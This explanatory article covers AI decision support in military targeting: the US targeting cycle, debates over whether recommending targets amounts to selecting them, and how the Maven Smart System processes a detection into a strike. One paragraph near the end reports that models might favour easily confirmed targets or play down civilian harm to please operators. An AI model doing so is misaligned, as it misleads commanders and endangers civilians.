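# AI decision support in military command, and the line between advising commanders and selecting targets

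## How militaries plan strikes and where decision support fits

AI decision support in military command is the use of software, much of it now built on machine learning, to help commanders and their staffs understand a situation and choose what to do. Armed forces use it to forecast breakdowns, plan supply, run wargames, study an adversary and propose targets. Proposing targets has drawn the most attention, especially since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours; hundreds a day followed for five weeks. Officials say the software only advises and people decide. Critics reply that recommending targets at such speed and scale amounts to selecting them.

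Command and control is the authority, people and communications a commander uses to direct forces. A US joint headquarters directs units from more than one service. It has separate directorates for intelligence, operations, logistics and plans, and a military lawyer who advises the commander. Subordinate component commands for air, land and sea forces do much of the detailed planning.

### What a decision support system does

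A decision support system is software that gathers data and offers information, predictions or recommendations to a person who decides. Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no single clean definition of an AI-enabled system in the literature. Their paper *Beyond Targeting* (2026) instead lists six functions that such a system performs and illustrates each with the example of keeping artillery units supplied with ammunition.

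| Function | What the software does | In ammunition resupply |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and connects them in one constantly updated store | Stock counts, planned fire missions, road conditions, available trucks |
| Generate | Produces insights suited to one user's job | The units likeliest to run short, with options for resupplying them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and reports | A planner's screen showing only the routes and depots in one sector |
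| Automate | Carries out routine steps that put a decision into effect | An up-to-date draft order, ready for the commander to review and send |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture | Depot, transport unit and battery work from the same figures |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Fire plans arrive from the artillery control system without retyping |

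The ammunition planner is a proposal, though parts of it may be in development. The list already stretches the ordinary sense of "support", because automating means acting on a decision as well as informing it. For example, once a person approves, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command platform, sends target data and fire orders to artillery units. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, also object to "support" and "assist" because the words presume that the software strengthens human judgement, when in many cases it appears to weaken it. They keep the term because it is widely used.

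### Rule-based aids before machine learning

Militaries had computer decision aids long before the current wave of AI. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date the first decision support systems to the 1970s. Those systems followed complex decision trees, which programmers gradually expanded with more knowledge of the field. A rule-based program always gives the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed.

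Some early systems could engage targets as well as calculate. In the 1980s the US military deployed the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which contained expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. When operators switched on the automatic mode, both could engage incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves, without machine learning.

During the 1991 Gulf War, logistics planners got their own decision aid, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which estimated whether the available transport could support a plan for moving forces. According to the Wikipedia article *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, developers built a working prototype in eight weeks and delivered it to US Transportation Command as Operation Desert Storm began. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992)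 documented the finished design for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. SRI International, a research institute, later used a program called SOCAP to produce input for DART. SOCAP was an early program for generating courses of action, meaning possible plans to put before a commander, and DART tested whether the forces each plan required could be moved.

A second Gulf War system, the Airlift Deployment Analysis System, scheduled aircraft and crews for the airlift. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* recounts how the Military Airlift Command and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built it. The command averaged more than 100 missions a day, and a typical mission took three days, touched seven or more airfields and cost $280,000. By August 1991, the paper reports, more than 25,000 missions had carried over 966,000 passengers and 774,000 tons of cargo.

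Developers used to write the rules for these tools by hand. With machine learning, they instead train a system on large volumes of data, from which it extracts patterns. Wood and colleagues describe computer vision that detects and labels tanks or aircraft in images and video, models that sift intercepted signals, and large language models, trained on huge amounts of text, that draft briefings and summaries. People often find it hard to trace how such a system got from its input to its output, whereas a patient reader could do so with a decision tree.

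Four military uses of the newer systems are relevant here: supply and maintenance, wargames, analysis of adversaries, and targeting. They differ in how directly they contribute to a strike. Predicting where an enemy commander will sleep comes close to naming someone as a target, while predicting that a truck's gearbox will fail does not.

### The targeting cycle

Soldiers use "targeting" to mean the whole targeting cycle, in which a force sets its aims, finds and checks targets, matches weapons to them, strikes and assesses the result. The everyday sense of the word covers only the strike. US doctrine defines targeting as "selecting and prioritizing targets" and matching a response to them, and the British and NATO definitions also contain the word "selecting". Target selection, the choice of which person, object or place to attack, happens in stages and has no single step of its own in the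 cycle.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the targeting cycle into six phases. These are still the standard teaching, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) covers the same six with officers in ten days. Suppose a commander wants to ground an enemy air force.

In the first phase, the commander sets objectives and priorities based on guidance from the president and the defence secretary, and specifies who may validate targets and who may approve the final list.

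The next step is target development, in which intelligence analysts and targeting specialists study the enemy air force as a system of runways, radars, munitions and fuel. They judge each part by its criticality and vulnerability. Criticality depends on how much the system relies on the part and how fast the enemy could repair it. Vulnerability is lower if the enemy has reserves or has dispersed the site. A fuel depot might rank high on both. The analysts open an electronic folder on the depot, fill it with intelligence and legal information, and add the depot to a list of candidate targets.

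Two checks with easily confused names follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. Vetting is optional in the 2018 doctrine. The commander requests it when there is a high risk that analysts have misidentified a place, or when civilians may also use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reasoned that vetting every target would overload the agencies and draw attention away from the risky cases. The commander is not bound by an unfavourable result. The doctrine is not entirely consistent, since it elsewhere describes planned targets as "properly vetted", and the rule may have changed, since the 2026 syllabus cites a later edition of the detailed standards. In validation, a board or similar body confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and that attacking it would comply with the rules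 of engagement and the law of war.

That law imposes three main duties on an attacker. Distinction requires a force to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and limit civilian harm. The intelligence directorate maintains a separate no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies of neutral countries and other protected places. Validated targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how forces may attack them.

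In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the target. This step, called weaponeering, already relies heavily on computation. Models use the target's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall to calculate the probability of a given level of damage. Certified staff also estimate the collateral damage each weapon would cause. The commander considers their estimate when judging proportionality, but under the doctrine nobody may authorise a strike that endangers civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the defence secretary or the president.

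Approval is the fourth phase. Components nominate targets, planners rank them, and the commander or a delegate accepts, rejects or amends the ranked list. The list may hold more targets than the force can hit, so planners draw a line where they expect resources to run out. A depot that everyone agrees is a lawful target may therefore escape attack that day because it ranks just below the line.

Orders then go to the units. Pilots and their planners work out the mission, confirm that the target's location and identity still match the folder, and strike. In the last phase, analysts assess the damage to the target, how the weapons performed and any harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. Their findings inform the next round of targeting. The phases overlap in practice, and Nadibaidze and colleagues see a possible use for decision support in each.

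British practice formalizes more of this through grants of authority. Tollast and colleagues explain that a targeting directive defines what counts as a target and who may make which decision, and that someone with the right authority must accept any risk to civilians that remains after staff have quantified and reduced it. Ministers and senior officials make the decisions on the most sensitive targets themselves.

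### Planned targets and targets found during a mission

The fuel depot is a planned target, developed through a process known in doctrine as deliberate targeting. The staff work may take days or weeks. The US air tasking cycle, which turns approved targets into a day's flights, alone takes 72 hours.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up in the meantime, usually within the current 24 hours. A mobile missile launcher may have been on a list for months without anyone knowing its location, or it may be unexpected. Staff then work through a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors detect the launcher, analysts establish its identity and position, and someone keeps it in view. In the "target" step, the operations staff must validate it, check legal and other restrictions, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and get approval. That work took three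 phases for the depot, but staff may have to finish it here before the launcher drives off.

The same general standards of intelligence apply to planned targets and targets of opportunity, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that staff may have less detail about a target of opportunity before striking it. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, it may perform nearly every step itself, with what the doctrine describes as a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Software that saves time is most useful in these strikes, but they also leave the least time to check its recommendations.

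### Which decision the human makes

Debates about military AI commonly divide the human role into three types. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it, as when a crew watches a Patriot battery in automatic mode. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one is in a position to approve or stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, whether or not a supervisor can intervene.

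These labels fit a single action well, but a strike on the depot involves a series of decisions by different people: that fuel is worth attacking, that this building holds fuel, that the law permits the attack, that the likely harm to civilians is acceptable, that the depot ranks high enough on the target list, and that the bomb should fall now. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on X that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reproduce. His statement would be true if a person signed off the list at the end, even if software had found, described and ranked everything on it.

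Even without AI, the person who releases a weapon may exercise little judgment. Merel Ekelhof, who studies targeting practice, describes a routine mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An F-16 pilot is to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Planners have already chosen, vetted and validated the compound, and estimated that collateral damage will be low. The pilot flies to the release area, where a computer suggests the best moment to release the bombs, and presses the switch, very probably without ever seeing the compound. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. The campaign group Article 36 holds that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without understanding, is not human control in any substantive sense. One could answer that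 the pilot knows what the target is and what the bomb will do.

Ekelhof thinks this debate focuses on the wrong person. Many people exercise control at many points in modern targeting, so the question is whether the organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. The case is hypothetical, though it draws on a project involving more than 50 practitioners. It favours the argument because the target is planned and the risk to civilians is low, which leaves the pilot little to judge. Ekelhof grants that the pilot's legal role may be very different in dynamic targeting.

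The point about distributed control still seems right, but it does not settle the dispute over AI. If no single person chose a target from start to finish, then software that does part of the analysts' work has not, by that fact alone, taken the choice away from humans. But final human approval proves very little about who made the choice. Dorsey and Bo (2025) develop this second point in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that decision support now reaches into the identification, selection and nomination of targets, and that it can narrow the human role in decisions that carry legal weight long before anyone is asked for final approval.

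## Three views of the line between advice and target selection

Most people in this dispute agree that software proposes targets and a person approves them. They disagree about how much the approval decides. US commanders and several Washington research centres hold that the software advises and the commander chooses (the advisory view). Dorsey and Bo, along with human rights groups and other legal scholars, hold that recommending targets by the thousand amounts to selecting them (the de facto selection view). Others think both camps pay too much attention to the software, and that the armed force settles the outcome through the data it keeps, the people it trains and the pace it demands (the organisational view).

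One person can hold more than one of these views. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, led Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme that produced the Maven Smart System. He wants a person to approve every target but worries that approval may become rubber-stamping.

The dispute sharpened after a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). People on both sides use the word "selection", so the word does little to settle the dispute. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that AI played a major role in selecting targets. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (2026) reports that Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI in target selection because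 software can process far more data than people can.

### AI advises and commanders decide

The advisory argument starts from a shortage of analysts. Votel recalls that US forces in counterterrorism campaigns left a lot of information unused because they had too few people to process it. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* also quotes Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and another early head of Project Maven. He estimates that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it.

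The argument continues that software can gather information and leave the judgment to people. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper promised humans would always make the final decisions, and added that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. A month later he told a Pentagon briefing that "Humans are always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. In their CSIS analysis, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen describe a division of labour in which a computer vision model marks a possible target on a video feed and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. They conclude that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect much the same result if the military uses such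 software to plan flights and move ammunition.

The last premise is that better information spares civilians. Large, careful staffs have made terrible mistakes without these tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool meant to catch such errors by searching a set radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The search always includes the global no-strike list, but it can be out of date, so Palantir wants to add phone-location data, recent photographs and reports from aid workers. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, thinks AI could help militaries improve their record, but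 sees a tension between the speed it offers and the time it takes to check who is living near a target.

If all of this is right, a commander with Maven knows more about each target than one without it, has more time to think and can still refuse. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, therefore draws the line elsewhere. In Task & Purpose, he separates AI that supports the "kill chain", the process of identifying and striking targets, from AI that controls it. His test is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

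The argument depends most on its premise about time, which has the least evidence behind it. Because the interface lets analysts check labels, Mande and Allen infer that judgment stays good, but they report no measurement of how well analysts check them. A military can also use the saved hours for something other than judgment. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003, and CSIS credits the system with a tenfold rise in the number of targets US forces could strike in a day. Smaller staffs and longer target lists could use up all the time the software saves, leaving no extra time to think about each target.

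Some of the caution comes from the same research centres. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* urges commanders to balance enthusiasm for these systems with an understanding of their limits. Probasco later discussed AI's possible effects on human judgment in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, announced in CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026).

#### Approving targets or approving rules

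People who hold the advisory view disagree about what a person must approve. Cooper's wording implies a decision about each target, and Shanahan is just as strict. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, the transcript of a panel held about three months into the war, a questioner asks whether a person should check every site in a campaign of a thousand strikes a day. Shanahan replies, "Absolutely, positively, must be."

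Others would spread human authority across more of the process and rely less on the final approval. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues for human influence at every stage of a decision and for building legal and policy limits into the models' objectives. Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, proposes graded levels of machine authority ("advise, recommend, orchestrate") in *Agentic Warfare*. Under its proposal, supply and planning could use more machine support soon, while lethal functions would need more human judgment. Palantir's UK defence lead told Janes (2026) that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to what a military requires.

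Deptula's experience shows why per-target approval irritates some commanders. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early in the Afghan war nobody could drop a bomb until the four-star general in charge of Central Command had approved it. In 2015, planners told him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. Deptula objects to how senior the approver was and how much certainty the rules required. He does not argue for removing people, but he expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, which no general could examine one at a time.

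One option is to approve rules or batches of targets in advance. For example, a commander might authorise, before the day's flying, strikes on any mobile launcher that software identifies with high confidence inside a certain valley. The software then picks each launcher under a rule the commander has approved. US policy does not clearly forbid this. Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not prohibit even weapons that select their own targets. It requires two senior reviews and "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, sets out British and NATO standards that use "appropriate" in a similarly loose way. Cooper's assurance is therefore a promise about how his command works. A commander who approved batches could not honestly repeat it, because no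 person would have decided on each target.

### Recommending at scale is selecting

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways set out the opposing case with an imagined mission. Analysts ask a system to find and rank targets. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts from civilians nearby, then returns a ranked list with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of collateral damage for each target. One analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft or other weapons already in place. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and raises its estimate of the danger to civilians. The commander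 and a military lawyer must now weigh that danger against the chance that the target escapes.

Commanders face a real dilemma and may take it seriously, but the system supplies every quantity they weigh, and they never consider the sites it ranks too low to show them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

Human intelligence officers have also always given commanders shortlists, and few people would say that this meant the officers had taken over command. The de facto selection view needs a reason to treat a software shortlist differently.

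Rosa Villar, a doctoral candidate in international law at the University of Aberdeen, bases the line on what the person approving a target can know. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar accepts systems that gather and display information, because the operator can still work out who or what is a lawful target. Villar objects to software that generates target profiles. Such software picks out features it rates as relevant, which may have no legal meaning, and returns a finished candidate. The operator never learns enough about the surrounding situation to interpret those data points, and approval becomes a "nominal input". This is the most exact line anyone in the debate has proposed, and Maven falls on both sides of it because it both displays information and generates target profiles.

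Villar may overstate how completely a finished profile excludes the operator. In the example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, each entry on the list comes with its sources, which an analyst could read given an hour. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives reason to doubt that reading them would be enough, because secrecy, missing documentation or the workings of the model itself may hide how the system got from the sources to the score. The decision-maker then applies the law to an account of the situation that no one present can test.

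Errors are hardest to notice when they match what the officer already expects. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, gives the example of software that studies how people walk in order to spot threats, and that may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data. Although the software has not legally classified that person as a fighter, it has changed how the officer sees them.

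The other reason for treating software differently is volume. GZERO Media (2026) reports an estimate from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who has written a book on Project Maven, that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check them is quietly eroding. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who sat on the Council on Foreign Relations panel with Shanahan, calculated that a thousand strikes in a day leaves about seventy seconds for each decision. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 gives 86 seconds, and either figure assumes that one person reviews the targets in turn on the day of the strike. Staffs work in parallel, and analysts will have studied many planned targets long before. The calculation fits targets found during a mission better. Human Rights Watch cites reporting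 that officers spent around 20 seconds on each person whom Israel's Lavender system marked as a suspected militant in Gaza.

The argument is that most people will approve what the software recommends, because it determines what they see and how confident they should feel about it, they cannot readily check its work, and they have too little time to try. Human Rights Watch describes the danger as life-and-death decisions becoming "de facto automated". Nadibaidze and colleagues, at the University of Southern Denmark, object to the word "support" out of a similar concern.

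The critics propose different remedies. Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would keep the systems, make one named person accountable for each engagement and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. Their proposal is close to Shanahan's position. It would also give up much of the speed for which militaries bought the software, since they would need either a very large staff to review 5,000 targets a day carefully or a shorter list of targets.

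### Organisations decide the outcome

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) begins with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. The Kunduz strike killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof, who teaches law at the University of Richmond, argues that in both cases the operators read ambiguous information as evidence that they had a lawful target. People who later studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification had caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. On this account, AI adds speed, scale and some new kinds of error to a process that was already going wrong. Crootof thinks that bad data, which AI did not create, probably led to the Minab strike too.

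Crootof doesn't trust a human in the loop to fix the problem either. In 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* labelled an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the label, including the aircraft's size, but shot the airliner down anyway, killing 290 people. Human Rights Watch could use the same case, but Crootof draws a different lesson from it, that an armed force can design a decision process around the known weaknesses of people and machines if it wants to.

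The Pentagon had started to do something like this. In 2022 it published an action plan for reducing civilian harm, and it later hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof says the department scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Crootof argues that this kind of care need not make the military less effective, because special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. The essay gives no figures for this, and better intelligence could have produced both improvements.

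A second strand of the argument is that organisations use the same tools differently. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an international relations scholar and former Navy intelligence officer writes that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them. Some organisations waste good technology, while others compensate for bad technology. If so, knowing that a force has Maven does not tell an observer much about how it will choose its targets.

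Shanahan, who has worked in targeting, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that AI may help to find a target, but that a commander, usually a three-star officer, decides whether to hit it. For a target that turns up during a mission, the whole process may take less than ten minutes, and policy determines how much review happens between finding the target and deciding to hit it. He has also seen war put pressure on that policy. After about two weeks of any campaign, he says, the planned target list runs down and there is demand for more targets. A force that boasts of hitting a thousand targets a day may no longer be considering whether hitting the right ten would be enough.

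The targeting staff who should question the AI's recommendations are scarce. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Shanahan thinks targeting declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He used to say that AI would give targeting staff time back to review things, but on the panel he said he was no longer sure, because the pressure to do more had become so intense. Coming from one of the people who built the system, this doubt seriously weakens the advisory view's premise that AI gives staff more time for review.

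Shanahan does not oppose the technology. He thinks people sometimes hold machines to a higher standard than humans, and he wants evidence that compares humans alone, machines alone and the two together. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites officials and others who go further and say that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab. They are both blaming the organisation and praising the software, and their claim is so far a conjecture. Shanahan admitted to the panel that he had few facts about the strike and was going largely on instinct.

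The organisational view risks being true by definition. An organisation buys Maven, decides which data to connect to it and sets the time for review, so any failure of the software can count as a failure of the organisation. To make the view testable, its holders must make the narrower claim that, given the same data, staff and time for review, adding AI makes little difference to how well a force chooses its targets. One can reject this claim without blaming the machine. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, insists that people must answer for Minab but also warns that technology may come to drive human decisions.

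### Where the views part

The views lead to different expectations on seven questions.

| Question | If AI only advises | If recommending is selecting | If organisations decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does selection happen? | When the commander approves a target | When software finds, scores and ranks candidates | In earlier choices about data, priorities and staff |
| Do uses outside targeting stay separate? | Largely, and they offer gains of their own | Only while their outputs stay out of target lists | It depends on who shares data with whom |
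| How reliable are the predictions and plans? | Good enough to improve on an overloaded staff | Wrong in ways that users cannot see | As good as the data and testing behind them |
| Do reviewers catch errors? | Usually, since they have more time to judge | Often not, at high volume | Where the force trains them and gives them time |
| What happens to civilians? | Fewer mistakes per strike | More harm, as errors multiply with the strikes | Harm rises and falls with safeguards, with or without AI |
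| Do the rules apply? | Yes, and human judgment satisfies them | The law does, but weapons policy leaves a gap | Yes, but accidents leave victims without a remedy |
| Who can enforce limits? | The chain of command | States, through a moratorium and new rules | Defence ministries, if something makes them care |

People who otherwise agree are divided over other uses of AI. Wood and colleagues warn that criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another, and Human Rights Watch leaves logistics, training and maintenance out of its main concern. The US Defense Logistics Agency cites more than 200 uses of AI, however, and RUSI warns that treating them as office software can hide how they shape operations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give an example, though not as a criticism. Maven has made artillery so quick to respond that units will run out of shells unless resupply also speeds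 up. Software that only manages ammunition supply would then help determine how many targets a force can strike.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways list reliability failures that researchers have observed in experiments with advanced models and that could plausibly recur in military use. A model may learn to favour minor targets because they are easy to confirm, or play down civilian harm because that is what its operators would like to hear. Shanahan raised a more basic concern, telling the Council on Foreign Relations panel that he was not convinced anyone had independently evaluated the commercial models before they were used in combat.

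Approval rates alone cannot show whether reviewers do their job. A commander might accept 95 per cent of recommendations because they are good or because nobody reads them. It is more useful to compare how often reviewers approve wrong recommendations and right ones. If the rates are about the same, the advisory view is seriously weakened, even if someone signed off on every target. It would also be weakened if records showed that forces had used the time they saved to carry out more strikes without scrutinising each one more closely.

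The de facto selection view would be weaker if busy reviewers regularly rejected bad recommendations or reordered the list for their own reasons. It would also be weaker if commanders approved lists compiled by human analysts just as quickly and with as little scrutiny, because even if approval were a formality, AI would not have made it one.

That second result would support Crootof and Shanahan's view. Evidence against it would be a comparison in which the data, training and time for review stayed the same, but the error rate still moved sharply up or down once people worked from a machine's recommendations. No such comparison exists for the war in Iran. Feldstein told the panel that either the error rate there is classified or nobody has worked it out.

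## How the Maven Smart System turns data into a strike

If software selects targets, it should be possible to find the step where that happens. The Maven Smart System is the best place to look because it is the main US targeting platform and the Pentagon and Palantir have shown parts of it publicly. It grew out of Project Maven, which began with a much narrower task.

### From labelling video to managing strikes

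The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because it had too few analysts to watch its drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes the demonstration that won the project support. A colleague of Drew Cukor, then the project's chief, paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Special operators in Somalia had the first algorithms by the end of 2017, but found them useless and disconnected them. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that this was partly because the model analyzed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. Opinion began to shift after a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners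 had missed.

Officials said publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that Cukor wanted not just labels but a digital map on which a user could click a dot, take its coordinates and target it. He hoped Google would build the map, but Google let its contract lapse after employees protested, and Palantir developed the prototype that became the Maven Smart System.

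Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that the project had needed more than better detection. In the talk, transcribed in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, he showed a photograph of an operations centre full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. It was taken during an exercise with the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys to crises at short notice. The project had been sending AI detections to people who then moved them by hand through eight or nine separate systems. Stanley's team concluded that "the real issue is workflow", so the software expanded from spotting objects to the later steps, where staffs nominate targets, choose weapons and send orders.

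The corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. In February 2024, after US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, describes this as the first public statement of its kind about individual US strikes. According to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024), a five-year contract opened the platform three months later to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations.

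Every combatant command now uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo dated 9 March 2026, deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had raised demand.

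### One detection, from sensor to strike

Suppose an enemy missile launcher is parked under trees beside a warehouse. Stanley's demonstration, the CSIS account and Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a product sheet for its target-management software, together indicate how the platform would process the launcher as a target. These are sales material and public demonstrations, so a unit at war may set up the platform differently.

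The launcher first has to appear in a data feed. Central Command's version drew on 179 data feeds in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The feeds include drone video, satellite imagery, radar and intercepted signals. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, adds phone locations and social media posts. The user sees a single map with layers to switch on and off. The choice of feeds filters targets before the system ranks any of them, because a launcher in a valley that no sensor covers will never become a candidate. Whoever approved a feed also, in effect, approved whatever later arrives through it, including an outdated map layer.

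A computer vision model then draws a yellow box around the launcher. Friendly forces and no-strike places have blue outlines. The boxes draw the analyst's attention. Manson told Hendrix that the team working on the Somalia algorithms had to choose between a box and a solid blob, which might hide what a person was carrying on their shoulder. Analysts can reject a bad label, and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that soldiers in exercises switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Analysts would find it much harder to notice a missing label, such as a launcher with no box or a school with no blue outline.

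Next the analyst confirms the label, sometimes very quickly. According to GZERO Media, Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each item.

Right-clicking the box brings up the option "Nominate to board", which turns the launcher into a card on a shared board. The board's columns run from deliberate and dynamic targets, through pairing with a weapon and execution, to damage assessment. The card has a target record with a location, attached images and documents, a log of changes and the approvals required. The software can bring in the no-strike list and warn that intelligence is getting old. It also applies priorities that people have set beforehand, using a list of high-payoff targets, the kinds a commander most wants to hit, to show users what they can add to the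 board.

What each person sees depends on their role. In Palantir's example, an imagery analyst sees only the columns for targets under investigation and targets sent for approval. An officer later in the process sees a card for a launcher with the evidence attached, and can either open the images or move the card along, trusting that the analyst checked them properly. Authorised users decide which approvals a sensitive target needs, so each headquarters partly decides how much rechecking happens. Targets have to be validated against the rules of engagement and the law of war somewhere on this board, but Stanley said only that each column involves a different kind of decision before he moved on to choosing a weapon.

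For that choice, the software ranks the aircraft, guns and vehicles that could strike by time to target, distance, fuel and munitions. The user can change the weight of each criterion and let the ranking update as the situation changes. In the demonstration, the top match was an armoured vehicle with a heavy machine gun, four minutes and 23 seconds from the target. The Decoder relays a Guardian report that the system also takes account of stockpiles and weapons' past performance. The criteria on the screen did not include expected harm to civilians. US doctrine requires staff to estimate that separately, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company now emphasises civilian protection. A user who approves the top match is choosing how to hit the target, and can do so without checking again that it is a launcher.

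After approval, the same system sends the order. It could do this in a simple form by the summer of 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in which a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as the target. Soldiers approved the target, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Finally, sensors record the result. The panel in Stanley's demonstration showed "Destroyed" and "No collateral damage", each with a figure above 95 per cent. According to Klare, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so a mistaken report could lead to an unnecessary second strike or take a working launcher off the list.

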